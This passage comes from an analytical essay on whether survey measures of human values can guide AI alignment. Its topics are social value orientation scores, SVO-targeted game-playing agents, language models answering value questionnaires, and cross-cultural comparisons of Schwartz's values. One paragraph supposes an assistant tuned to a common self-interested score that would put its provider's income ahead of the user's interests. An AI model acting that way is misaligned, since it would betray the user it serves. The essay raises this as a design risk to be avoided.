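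Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the Slider's items. On items 3 to 6, the option that gives respondents the most points also gives them the biggest lead over the other person, so competitors and individualists answer alike. Only items 1 and 2 can distinguish them. A respondent who picks the competitive option on five items but the middle option on item 1, leaving the other person with 50 points instead of 15, scores −8.3° and counts as an individualist. The Triple Dominance Measure offers a competitive option in every question and may encourage people to compete.

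The difference matters because competitors don't behave like other self-interested people. Liu and colleagues asked respondents how many of 100 people would return a lost wallet with the money in it. Competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure expected 32, individualists 37 and prosocials 41. Competitors were also the least likely to leave a stranger a choice between different items. If a developer described a population using Slider categories, competitors would almost disappear from the description, more so in some countries than in others.

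Random answers cause a different error. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, found that the Slider classifies the vast majority of them as prosocial or individualistic. This happens because someone who picks at random will on average land in the middle of each line, which gives means of 80 for oneself and 62.5 for the other person. The resulting angle of 22.6° is almost exactly the boundary between the two categories. A person who clicked without reading, or a language model that didn't understand the task, could easily be scored as mildly prosocial.

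Researchers can catch many of these cases. They can check for contradictions, such as preferring the prosocial point to the individualistic one, the individualistic to the competitive, and the competitive to the prosocial. They can also measure how far a respondent's average choice lies from the centre of the circle. Consistent respondents are more than 40 points away, while random respondents average 32.5, below the usual cut-off of 35. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues discarded about 14% of their responses using these two checks.

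### Agents with a target angle

AI researchers used SVO before they had capable chatbots, at first to study programs that play games. Zuckerman, Cheng and Nau (2018), in *Modelling agent's preferences by its designer's social value orientation*, asked whether such programs, called agents, share the orientation of the people who write them. Students took an SVO test and wrote agents to play long series of randomly generated two-player games. The agents couldn't answer a questionnaire, so Zuckerman and colleagues estimated their orientation from how they would play against an opponent that moved at random. The correlation between designers' and agents' orientations was medium to high. Other agents also played better against a designer's agent when they were given the designer's score. The students had not tried to build their own orientation into the agents, which suggests that a system's treatment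 of others can reflect its developers even when nobody has chosen a target orientation.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, built the orientation in on purpose. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. They calculated a reward angle for each agent,

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

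and trained the agent to maximise

*U* = own reward − *w* × |target angle − *θ*|,

where *w* sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with 45° wants the same as the others get on average, and one with 90° wants everything to go to them. These angles are not interchangeable with Slider scores. Equal shares give 45° here but 37.5° on the Slider, so a developer can't copy a person's score into the formula without converting it.

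Groups of five agents played two apple-collecting games. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never grows back once an agent takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
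|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Pure altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. They can't all give everything away, because someone has to receive it, so most of them worked for the group while a few collected the apples. Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality. McKee and colleagues had chosen *w* to suit the pure altruists, so the comparison wasn't biased against them.

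The results also show that accurately copying human scores can be a poor way to design a group of AI agents, at least in simple games. In Cleanup, every population with an average target of 45° or less earned almost nothing. The average respondent in the Dutch panel scored 28° on the Slider, well short of equal shares, so a group of agents given that average would probably have let the river fill with pollution.

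Later work has kept the target angle. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) applies mixed targets to a wider set of games, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines SVO with a preference for fairness. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses the formula for agents that cooperate with people and notes that it depends only on the group's rewards. An agent trained on it gets the same bonus or penalty whether the others earned their apples or stole them.

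### Language models that answer the Slider

Researchers could use the Slider with language models almost unchanged. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* describes a 2023 test that assigns a model one of the four orientations. The model writes a description of a person with that orientation and may also write a goal for itself. It then answers the six items, and the researchers compare its angle with the ideal angle for the assigned orientation. Models of that period, including GPT-4, tended towards moderate choices and were worse at matching pronounced orientations.

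This test shows whether a model can follow an instruction when the right answer is fairly obvious, but not whether the orientation carries over to other decisions. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave models an angle and had them play a trading game about running a settlement on Mars. Models given low angles refused more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

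*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people directly, using the Centipede Game. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The player who ends it gets 75% of a pot and the other gets 25%. If a player passes, the pot grows and the other player decides. After six passes, each player gets nothing in one version of the game and half the pot in the other.

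Saponara and colleagues had eight models play first without instructions about SVO, and then with 56 profiles of real participants' Slider answers, weighted by how common each profile was. The profiles brought the models' probability of ending the game closer to people's. The average error fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the version with a fair ending and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version that ends with nothing. Higher angles generally made the models pass more often, as they do in people. However, in the version that ends with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched people better than six of the eight models did, even with the profiles.

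The models' own Slider scores were much less informative. GPT-5.4 changed from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Reversing the order of the options also shifted the scores, and on average they showed no relation to how the models played without a profile. Saponara and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason might give steadier scores. Still, the results support using SVO to represent differences between people more than to audit a model, because a model can turn someone else's profile into roughly suitable choices without having a stable orientation of its own to measure.

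### Whose "self"?

When Saponara and colleagues asked a model to choose for itself, they told it that its choice would determine its earnings, although a language model has none. The agents in McKee's games could gain apples, but an assistant that acts for a user has no payoff of its own to weigh against anyone else's.

Suppose the worker and a sister have to split the cost of their parent's care, and the worker asks an assistant to write the sister a proposal. The assistant could treat the worker, its user, as the "self". *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* takes this view of lawyers, describing their work as individualistic, with the client as the individual. The assistant could then apply the worker's own angle to the worker and the sister. At 37.5° it would suggest equal shares, and at 7.8° it would ask the sister to pay as much as possible.

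But the worker's angle describes how the worker treats a stranger, and the sister is not a stranger. Even a very generous worker may want an assistant that opens with a firm offer, just as generous people hire tough lawyers. Step 4 would then fail, because what people value in their own conduct would not match what they want from AI. A competitive angle causes a worse problem, because the assistant would look for ways to leave the sister poorer even when the worker gained nothing.

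Another answer is that the "self" is the company that provides the assistant, because it does have something to gain, such as the extra income it may earn if the worker buys a subscription. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82°, which means always putting one's own gain first. An assistant that matched this score would put the company's income before the user's interests whenever they conflicted. Few users would accept that, even though the score is common among people.

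The assistant could also be a third party who divides things between two others. Böhm and colleagues devised such a task, in which the chooser receives nothing and uses the six Slider items to divide money between a member of their own group and a member of another group. For an assistant, the user could be the group member and the sister the outsider.

The items raise different questions about loyalty. On item 1, the user gets 85 points whatever happens, so even a completely loyal assistant has no reason to leave the sister with 15 instead of 85. On item 6, the user has to give up 15 points for the sister to gain 35. An assistant that accepted this without asking would be giving away the user's money. Whether it may do so depends on what it owes the user and other people, and measuring the user's generosity can't settle that. Böhm and colleagues designed their task to study conflict between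 groups, so developers would need new data on how people want an assistant to choose.

### What a two-person money task leaves out

Concern for one person doesn't imply concern for outsiders. Böhm and colleagues recruited 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, who could keep their money or pay into a pool that benefited their own side and harmed the other. Fans who favoured their own group more strongly paid in more, and so did fans who gave more weight to a fellow fan's payoff relative to their own. A developer who raised a system's SVO angle to make it kinder could therefore make it more willing to hurt people outside the group it serves.

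People also favoured their own group to different degrees depending on who the outsiders were, so the weight someone gives an anonymous participant in the same study is a poor estimate of the weight they give a stranger abroad, let alone an enemy in a war. Replacing the other person with a group creates a further difficulty, because McKee's formula uses the average reward of the others. An agent therefore gets the same score whether four others receive 10 apples each or one receives 40 and the rest none.

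Future people are even harder to include. Researchers can't pay them, and they can't complain or cooperate in return. Some decisions also affect how many of them there will be, whereas the Slider always involves one other person. HarvestPatch rewards agents for leaving apples for later, but the same agents are still there to eat them.

Monetary payoffs also fail to reflect differences in need. Murphy and colleagues paid half a Swiss franc per point, which means more to a poor recipient than to a rich one, but respondents know nothing about the recipient. Liu and colleagues point out that economic games rarely include anything that might prompt altruism, such as another person's suffering. This may be why Frei and colleagues found only one altruistic score in six rounds of measurement, even though parents and carers make large sacrifices every day.

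Some goods can't be divided on a slider. The worker can move 15 points to a sister but can't transfer 15 points of health to the parent, who may care most about having a say in the decision. Someone could divide the money exactly as the parent would wish and still wrong the parent by choosing a nursing home without asking.

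## What cultures share, and whether their scores can be compared

When researchers call Schwartz's values universal, they may mean any of three things:

- People everywhere recognise the same values.
- The values are related in the same way everywhere, as the value circle describes.
- People everywhere rank the values in the same order.

Cultures can share the same list of values and the same circular arrangement of them and still rank those values differently. A developer would need agreement on the ranking to justify one set of priorities for everyone.

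### Recognition and the circle

The evidence is strongest that people in different cultures recognize the same values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested whether people in 49 cultural groups distinguish the 19 refined values. The values about other people's welfare and nature were distinct in nearly every group. Achievement and the two kinds of power were harder to tell apart, especially in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who face scarcity may need to pursue their own interests to survive, and have less reason to distinguish between ways of doing so. Humility did worst, with reliable scores in only four groups. On one of three standards of fit, their model was acceptable in only 45% of groups.

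Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the same questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it measured all 19 values consistently. Children seem to organise values much as adults do. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* found the broad adult structure in a picture-based survey of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

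The circle is more controversial. Researchers can draw its two axes diagonally, so that one separates personal from social values and the other separates growth values, such as self-direction and universalism, from protective ones, such as security. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) used 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey to measure how much of the variation in people's answers each axis accounts for. The growth–protection axis accounted for between 2% (Turkey in 2008) and 22% (Austria in 2002). Its share was below 5%, roughly what one of the 21 questions would contribute by itself, in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The share correlated at 0.76 with a country's development. Development did not affect the personal–social axis.

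Without the growth–protection axis, the circle flattens into a line, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security at one end and power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction at the other. This puts universalism and security, which are well apart on the circle, at the same end. If an AI system assumed that a Ukrainian user who cares about universalism must care less about security, it would be relying on a conflict that hardly appears in Ukrainian answers.

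Schwartz and Cieciuch's newer data seem to fit the theory better. The map for all 49 groups combined reproduced the theoretical order of the 19 values exactly. On the growth–protection dimension, 40 groups matched this map closely, and only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. However, each group's own data helped produce the map it was compared with. Several samples from poorer countries also consisted of young adults, with an average age of 23 in Ghana and 20 in Vietnam. The match was again better in more developed countries. Schwartz and the critics agree that development matters, but disagree about whether the circle is still universal when one of its axes is so weak.

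### The pan-cultural hierarchy

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, asked whether people also agree on which values matter most. They averaged answers to the Schwartz Value Survey from three sets of samples: schoolteachers from 56 nations, students from 54, and adults from 13, chosen to be at least roughly representative. The resulting order of importance is called the pan-cultural hierarchy. Ratings could run from −1 to 7, and they shifted each sample's averages to centre on 4.

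| Value | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

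They then correlated each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations in the same set. The median correlation was 0.92 for adults, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, and 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80. For teachers and students, the order stayed the same when each of eight world regions counted equally.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the hierarchy reflects what groups need to function, though they present this explanation as plausible rather than established. Families and other close groups depend on cooperation, which would explain why benevolence comes first. Societies also need people who are motivated to work and solve problems, and people withdraw their effort if they can never satisfy their own desires. Concern for outsiders matters in schools and workplaces but can threaten solidarity when groups are in conflict, which may be why universalism ranks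 below benevolence.

The correlations make the agreement look more detailed than it is. Power, tradition and stimulation score far below the other values in most places, and these gaps largely determine the correlations. If a nation had the averages in the adult column but with the top five values reversed, from conformity first to benevolence fifth, its averages would still correlate at 0.95 with the hierarchy. The worker with the sick parent has to weigh security against benevolence, which are both in the top five, so a correlation of 0.92 is little evidence that people in different countries would weigh them alike.

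Two of Schwartz and Bardi's samples show how much value priorities can vary. Teachers in Singapore ranked security first and hedonism eighth, while American students ranked security sixth and hedonism third. Each group correlates at 0.89 with the international average for its occupation, but the two correlate with each other at only about 0.47. Occupation explains some of this difference, since students everywhere rate hedonism higher than teachers do.

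The hierarchy is still useful as a baseline for seeing what is distinctive about a culture. Singaporean teachers rated benevolence second, but their average of 4.67 is almost the same as the 4.68 for teachers worldwide. They differ from teachers elsewhere in giving more importance to security, conformity and tradition.

The clearest exceptions were the black African samples, which all put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Ugandan students' priorities had the lowest correlation with the hierarchy, at 0.57. Students in Fiji and the Philippines gave similar answers. Some of these samples did not distinguish all ten values, and Schwartz and Bardi think that unreliable answers partly explain the poor match. But each African nation's priorities had an average correlation of over 0.9 with the others', and random answers would not agree so closely.

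The 13 adult samples could not reveal this alternative order, because the only African sample was of employed white South Africans, whose correlation of 0.97 was the highest of the 13. The lack of other African samples would affect the worker's question if the worker lived in Kampala. The Value Survey counts honouring parents and elders as part of conformity, so an AI that followed the pan-cultural hierarchy would give honouring them less weight than independence. Ugandan teachers and students, however, put conformity first.

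The same values rank highest and lowest across different questionnaires and periods. Schwartz and Bardi used data from 1988 to 1998. Schwartz and Cieciuch collected theirs with a portrait questionnaire between 2017 and 2020, and again found benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and tradition and power at the bottom.

### Differences within countries

National averages can agree even when individuals don't. Researchers measure how much of the variation lies between countries with the intraclass correlation:

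ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries).

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared people's values across countries using three datasets: the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries; the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in 19 European countries; and the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that people within a culture share and that distinguishes them from people in other cultures.

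The share of variation that lies between countries depends on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, analysed answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for 31% of the variation in views on sexuality and 26% in religion, but less than 10% in the qualities that people want children to have. They note that earlier studies also found the largest differences in religion, including Fischer and Schwartz's, where country accounted for about 25% of the variation in how much people valued being devout.

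When differences between countries account for 10% of the variation in people's scores, a national average is a poor guide to an individual. The correlation between people's scores and their country's average is then √0.10, or about 0.32, and knowing someone's country reduces the typical error in guessing their score by only 5%. Suppose one country's average is one standard deviation above the mean of all countries and another's is one standard deviation below. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one about 68% of the time, so a developer who guessed the order from nationality would be wrong about 32% of the time.

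These shares depend on the scales used and the countries sampled. Random error in short scales counts as variation within countries, which makes national differences look smaller. If a scale has a reliability of 0.6, a measured share of 10% corresponds to about 17% of the real variation. The pattern of shares across questions also changed when Palikot and colleagues added more Western countries, and the new pattern correlated at only 0.60 with the original.

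People can still disagree when the share is low, but most of their disagreement is with others in their own country. A developer who gave each country its own version of a chatbot would not address most of that disagreement, and could learn more by asking each user about their values.

### Values that have moved apart

Even if national averages are similar now, they may not stay that way. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analyzed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, it measured how widely the national averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

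In their first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in children. In the latest, the figures were 18% and 49%. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike, so the gaps are increasingly between regions. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among countries that had taken part in at least five rounds, so new countries joining the survey cannot explain it.

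On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between a country and the global midpoint grew by only about 0.003 per round. For the seven questions that diverged most, the gaps grew most clearly in the first five rounds and then levelled off. Most of these questions concern attitudes to particular practices, not basic values, so they don't contradict the pan-cultural hierarchy. People in two countries could keep putting benevolence first while their views on divorce diverge. But users ask chatbots about divorce more often than about benevolence in general, and a stable ranking of basic values would not give developers an answer about divorce that suits both countries.

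### How equal values can produce unequal scores

So far, the comparisons have taken the scores at face value. Researchers test whether this is justified with a model of how people answer each question:

score = intercept + loading × value + error.

The loading is how much the rating rises when the underlying value rises by one point. The intercept is the part of the rating that does not depend on how strongly the person holds the value. The intercept might be higher in one country because a translated phrase sounds especially respectable there. Measurement invariance means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. It has three levels.

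| Level | What has to be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which value | The list of values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How values relate to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

Suppose that people in Lagos and Oslo care equally about tradition, but that a question about family customs has a higher intercept in Lagos.

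| | Lagos | Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| True average for tradition | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Intercept | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 1.6 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 4.0 | 1.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.4 |

The survey shows a difference of 0.6 that doesn't exist. If the true average in Lagos were only 2.5, its score would be 3.6, and people there would still appear to value tradition more than people in Oslo, even though they valued it less. Surveying a million people would not help, because a large sample cancels random errors but not a difference in intercepts. Within each city, though, people who value tradition more score higher, and the increase is the same in both cities. Researchers could therefore correctly compare how strongly tradition relates to age in the two places.

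Schwartz and Cieciuch tested all three levels by requiring more of the model to be equal across the 49 groups at each level and checking how much worse it fitted. On the index below, 1 is a perfect fit, and a drop of more than about 0.01 from one level to the next suggests that the extra requirement does not hold.

| Group of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
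| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Equal loadings were acceptable for all the groups of values except self-enhancement, which came close after two adjustments to the model. Equal intercepts were not acceptable for any of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore declined to publish norms for each value, since comparing average scores between cultural groups could be misleading. This counts against step 2 of the argument, at least for worldwide comparisons of averages. A claim that people in one country value tradition more than people in another needs its own evidence that the intercepts match, and so does a claim that a language model's average is closer to one country's average than to another's.

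They do consider metric invariance enough for comparing value hierarchies. The formula gives reason to doubt this for values with similar scores, because a hierarchy compares the averages of different values, and each value has its own intercepts. In Schwartz and Bardi's adult samples, self-direction is only 0.04 points ahead of security, so a small shift in one intercept could reverse their order. The 2.37-point gap between benevolence and power is much less likely to be reversed. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because it removes a shift that affects all of a person's ratings but not one that affects only tradition.

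Researchers have two main ways to make some comparisons possible. One is to compare only similar countries. An earlier study of eight Westernised countries found that, for 10 of the 19 values, at least some of the intercepts matched in most of the countries. The other is to relax the test. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) examines a method that allows small differences between groups instead of requiring exact equality. This is reasonable if the differences are too small to change the conclusion, but large differences are still a problem.

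### Response styles, reference groups, translations and samples

Some people agree with almost anything a questionnaire proposes, a response style called acquiescence. In Strack and Dobewall's analysis, it accounted for from 12% of the variation in answers in Belgium to 32% in Turkey. Acquiescence was strongest where the growth–protection axis was weakest, so part of the apparent flattening of the circle may come from how people use the scale.

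Centring is the standard remedy for acquiescence, but it does not correct other response habits. Someone who answers 6, 4 and 2 has centred scores twice as far apart as someone with the same priorities who answers 5, 4 and 3. Centring can also turn careless answers into a misleading profile. Strack and Dobewall simulated a respondent who gave every question the same rating, and the resulting profile fell on the self-enhancement side of the circle, near the averages for Israel, Latvia and Turkey. Most people rate power well below their own average, so someone who rates everything equally seems to care about power more than most. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether response styles could explain the consensus they found and concluded that they could not.

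People may also exaggerate the importance of values that make them look good. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. This is good evidence that exaggeration doesn't explain differences between individuals. But if everyone exaggerated benevolence by the same amount, there would still be no correlation between this tendency and the ratings, and benevolence would rank too high.

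The reference-group effect occurs when people answer by comparing themselves with those around them. A fairly obedient person in a very obedient society, for example, may rate themselves as average. This would make countries look more alike than they are, so it is a natural objection to findings of consensus. Fischer and Schwartz ruled it out as an explanation for their results. It also seems unlikely to produce the hierarchy, because if people judged every value only against their neighbours, they would on average feel average about all of them, and benevolence would not score more than two points higher than power. The effect could still hide real differences between countries on a single value.

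Translators face a related problem, since a word such as "obedient" can be praise in one language and faintly insulting in another. For the portraits, native speakers translated the questions and had them translated back into English, and Schwartz reviewed both versions until he was satisfied. Schwartz and Bardi add that the Value Survey produced a similar order of values across 39 languages, despite somewhat different shades of meaning in each. They also split the questions for each value into random halves 20 times. The halves' averages correlated at 0.82 after a correction for length, so the hierarchy does not depend much on particular words. But these checks concern the overall order and can't show that a single question has the same intercept in two languages.

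The samples are a weaker point. Schwartz and Cieciuch used mostly convenience samples, people whom local researchers could easily recruit. In Schwartz and Bardi's adult data, Shanghai factory workers represented China, and residents of Osaka and Moscow represented Japan and Russia. Schwartz and Bardi respond that teachers and students ranked values in almost the same order as the adults, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97, so the hierarchy is probably not peculiar to one occupation. But teachers and students have more schooling than most people, so their answers are little help in judging what farmers with a few years of school would say.

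### Does a national average measure a culture?

Even if researchers solved all these problems and obtained a perfectly accurate average for each country, that average might not describe the country's culture. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) traces how Schwartz's view of culture changed. In 2006, he described culture as the meanings, beliefs and values prevalent among a society's members. By 2014, he treated it as something hidden that researchers can only infer from its effects.

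The earlier description makes the average of people's values a natural measure of culture. But that description is hard to reconcile with Fischer and Schwartz's finding of little evidence that values, apart from conformity, form a shared system of meanings. If culture instead exists partly outside individuals, for example in written works and in what people pass on to each other, the average is only indirect evidence of it. Schwartz continued to use averages as indirect evidence.

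Witte and colleagues argue that a country's average is unsuitable even for this role. Psychologists check that the questions on a scale correlate before averaging them, but nobody checks that the people in a country have correlated value rankings before averaging their scores. If the value circle is right, many people's rankings won't correlate. For each of the ten values, Witte and colleagues worked out the ideal ranking of all ten for someone who puts that value first. The benevolence-first and achievement-first rankings correlate at −0.93. Suppose half of a country's people have one of these two rankings and half have the other (1 is the most important).

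| Value | Benevolence first | Achievement first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 9.5 | 5.25 |
| Universalism | 3 | 9.5 | 6.25 |
| Self-direction | 5.5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| Stimulation | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Hedonism | 9.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Achievement | 9.5 | 1 | 5.25 |
| Power | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Security | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Tradition | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Conformity | 3 | 7 | 5 |

In the average, power, security, tradition and conformity tie for first, although nobody ranks any of them first. An AI system that followed the average would treat all ten values as almost equally important and suit neither half of the population.

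Witte and colleagues propose describing a country by how many people hold each kind of profile. They assign each respondent to whichever of the ten ideal rankings correlates best with that person's answers, and leave the person unclassified if that correlation is below 0.50. Using data from two rounds of the European Social Survey, they used these frequencies to place countries on two new dimensions, one from preservation to alteration and the other from dominance to amenability.

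Their method would reveal the split in the example. It also doesn't assume that the distance between ratings of 5 and 6 equals the distance between 2 and 3. But a difference in intercepts can still change which value a respondent appears to rank first. The ideal rankings also come from the circle, so they are least suitable in countries such as Turkey and Ukraine, where Strack and Dobewall found that one of the circle's axes almost disappears.

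Both approaches start from what people value for themselves, which can differ from what their society expects of them. *What Kinds of Value Motives* distinguishes these personal values from prescriptive ones. It notes that national averages of personal ratings predict people's moral attitudes, but which kind of cultural value is responsible remains unclear. For example, most people in the worker's country might put their own independence first, yet believe that everyone around them expects a child to stay at home with a sick parent. A survey of personal values would then miss the pressure on the worker, even if its averages were accurate.

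## From general values to judgements about particular cases

Even a perfect measurement of the worker's values would not show whether the worker should resign to care for a sick parent. But step 3 of the argument requires general scores to indicate what people would endorse in particular cases like this one.

### From a value to a choice

A value influences a choice only if something in the situation calls it to mind. A worker deciding whether to resign to care for a parent thinks of the parent's welfare when the hospital phones and of security when there is a rumour of redundancies. The worker might therefore lean towards resigning one day and staying another. The worker also has to see a particular act as serving the value. Someone who thinks that professional nurses would do a better job may not see resigning as the caring choice. A worker who does see it that way still has to weigh benevolence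 against security and anything else that matters.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish value traits from value states in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. A value trait is how important a value is to someone in general, which is what Schwartz's questionnaires measure. A value state is how important the value is to that person during a single act. Someone with a high trait score for benevolence is more sensitive to situations that call for it, but doesn't act benevolently on every occasion.

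Two studies looked for links between values and ordinary behaviour. In one, 703 people completed the 57-item portrait questionnaire and reported how often they had done each of 209 everyday things over a year. In the other, 374 people answered questions seven times a day for a week about what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. Both studies found meaningful links. But the first reported the ten acts most closely related to each value, and about ten of the 209 would show a significant link at the usual threshold even if the value were unrelated to all of them. In the second, people may have rated as important whichever values made their behaviour look sensible. A developer who has only a user's questionnaire also wouldn't know how important each value was to the user at a given moment.

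Some acts also serve opposite values for different people. One person may volunteer at a hospital out of benevolence, to help patients, while another does it for achievement, to impress employers. Across many people, the two motives can cancel out and leave volunteering uncorrelated with either value. Each volunteer may still have a strong reason that a developer could not find from the correlation.

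### How well scores predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, chose behaviours they expected to express each of the ten values and compared how often people did them with how important those people considered each value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to their corresponding behaviours. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

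This is unfortunate for the worker's question, because security and benevolence are both in the weakest group. In later studies of this kind, researchers used looking after a sick friend or relative as an example of behaviour that expresses benevolence. Many people would do this whether or not they rate benevolence highly, because their families expect it. If almost everyone does something, a value score is little help in predicting who will do it.

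In two earlier examples, the correlations were 0.24 between the SVO angle and cooperation, and 0.40 between universalism and readiness for contact with Arabs. Personality scores correlate with behaviour about as strongly. In a study that Skimina and colleagues took as a model, the ten everyday behaviours most closely related to each of five personality traits had an average correlation with that trait of between 0.18 and 0.36.

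To see what such figures mean for one decision, suppose that half of all people would resign in the worker's position and half would not. A developer guesses that everyone with an above-average benevolence score would resign and that everyone else would stay. If scores and the inclination to resign both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, the share of correct guesses is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

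with the arcsine in radians.

| Correlation | Variation that the score accounts for | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

Even a correlation of 0.4, which is high for this field, leaves the developer wrong about more than a third of people.

Scores predict what people do over many occasions better than what they do on one. Suppose that 20 kind acts each correlate at 0.2 with benevolence and at 0.2 with one another. The average of all 20 then correlates with benevolence at 0.41, because the accidents that affect single acts partly cancel. Studies that ask how often people did something in the past year also average over many occasions, so their correlations overstate how well a score predicts one choice. An assistant that used a profile to set the general tone of its advice over hundreds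 of conversations would have better support than one that used it to decide whether the worker should resign, a decision the worker will probably make only once.

### The same value, different acts

People can give a value the same rating but differ in their value instantiations, the concrete acts or situations they take to express it. The worker and a sister might both give benevolence the highest rating, though to the worker it means being at the parent's bedside and to the sister it means earning enough to pay for the best nursing home. Their profiles would be identical, so an assistant that relied on them could not detect the disagreement.

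The portrait questionnaires leave room for such differences because they describe people in general terms. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote all 40 descriptions in one version of the questionnaire as concrete habits. For example, they changed a person who keeps up inherited customs into one who cooks a grandmother's dishes on the same dates every year, and a person who values safe surroundings into one who double-checks the locks at night. They wrote these descriptions to test language models, but the changes also show how much the general descriptions leave open. Many people hold these values without having these habits, for example because they never cook or because they live where nobody locks the door.

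One remedy is to replace general values with values that belong to a particular kind of decision. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, developed a method called Axies for finding them. They used two collections of written opinions from Dutch citizens, 59,461 about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about one municipality's energy policy. Two groups of three researchers worked through each collection separately:

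1. Software shows each researcher an opinion that differs as much as possible from those the group has already seen.
2. The researcher names the value behind the opinion and adds keywords, and stops when new opinions no longer change the list.
3. The three researchers compare their lists, starting with the most similar pair of values, and merge the values that they consider the same.

This produced four lists of 9 to 14 values. The COVID-19 lists include mental health and economic security, and the energy lists include landscape preservation and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues then asked 72 online workers to label 100 opinions on each topic, using either one of these lists or Schwartz's ten values. The workers found values from the new lists in the opinions more often than Schwartz's values, and agreed more about which ones applied. They agreed poorly on all but two of Schwartz's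 values. Two people with policy training also judged each topic's own values more useful than Schwartz's for decisions on that topic.

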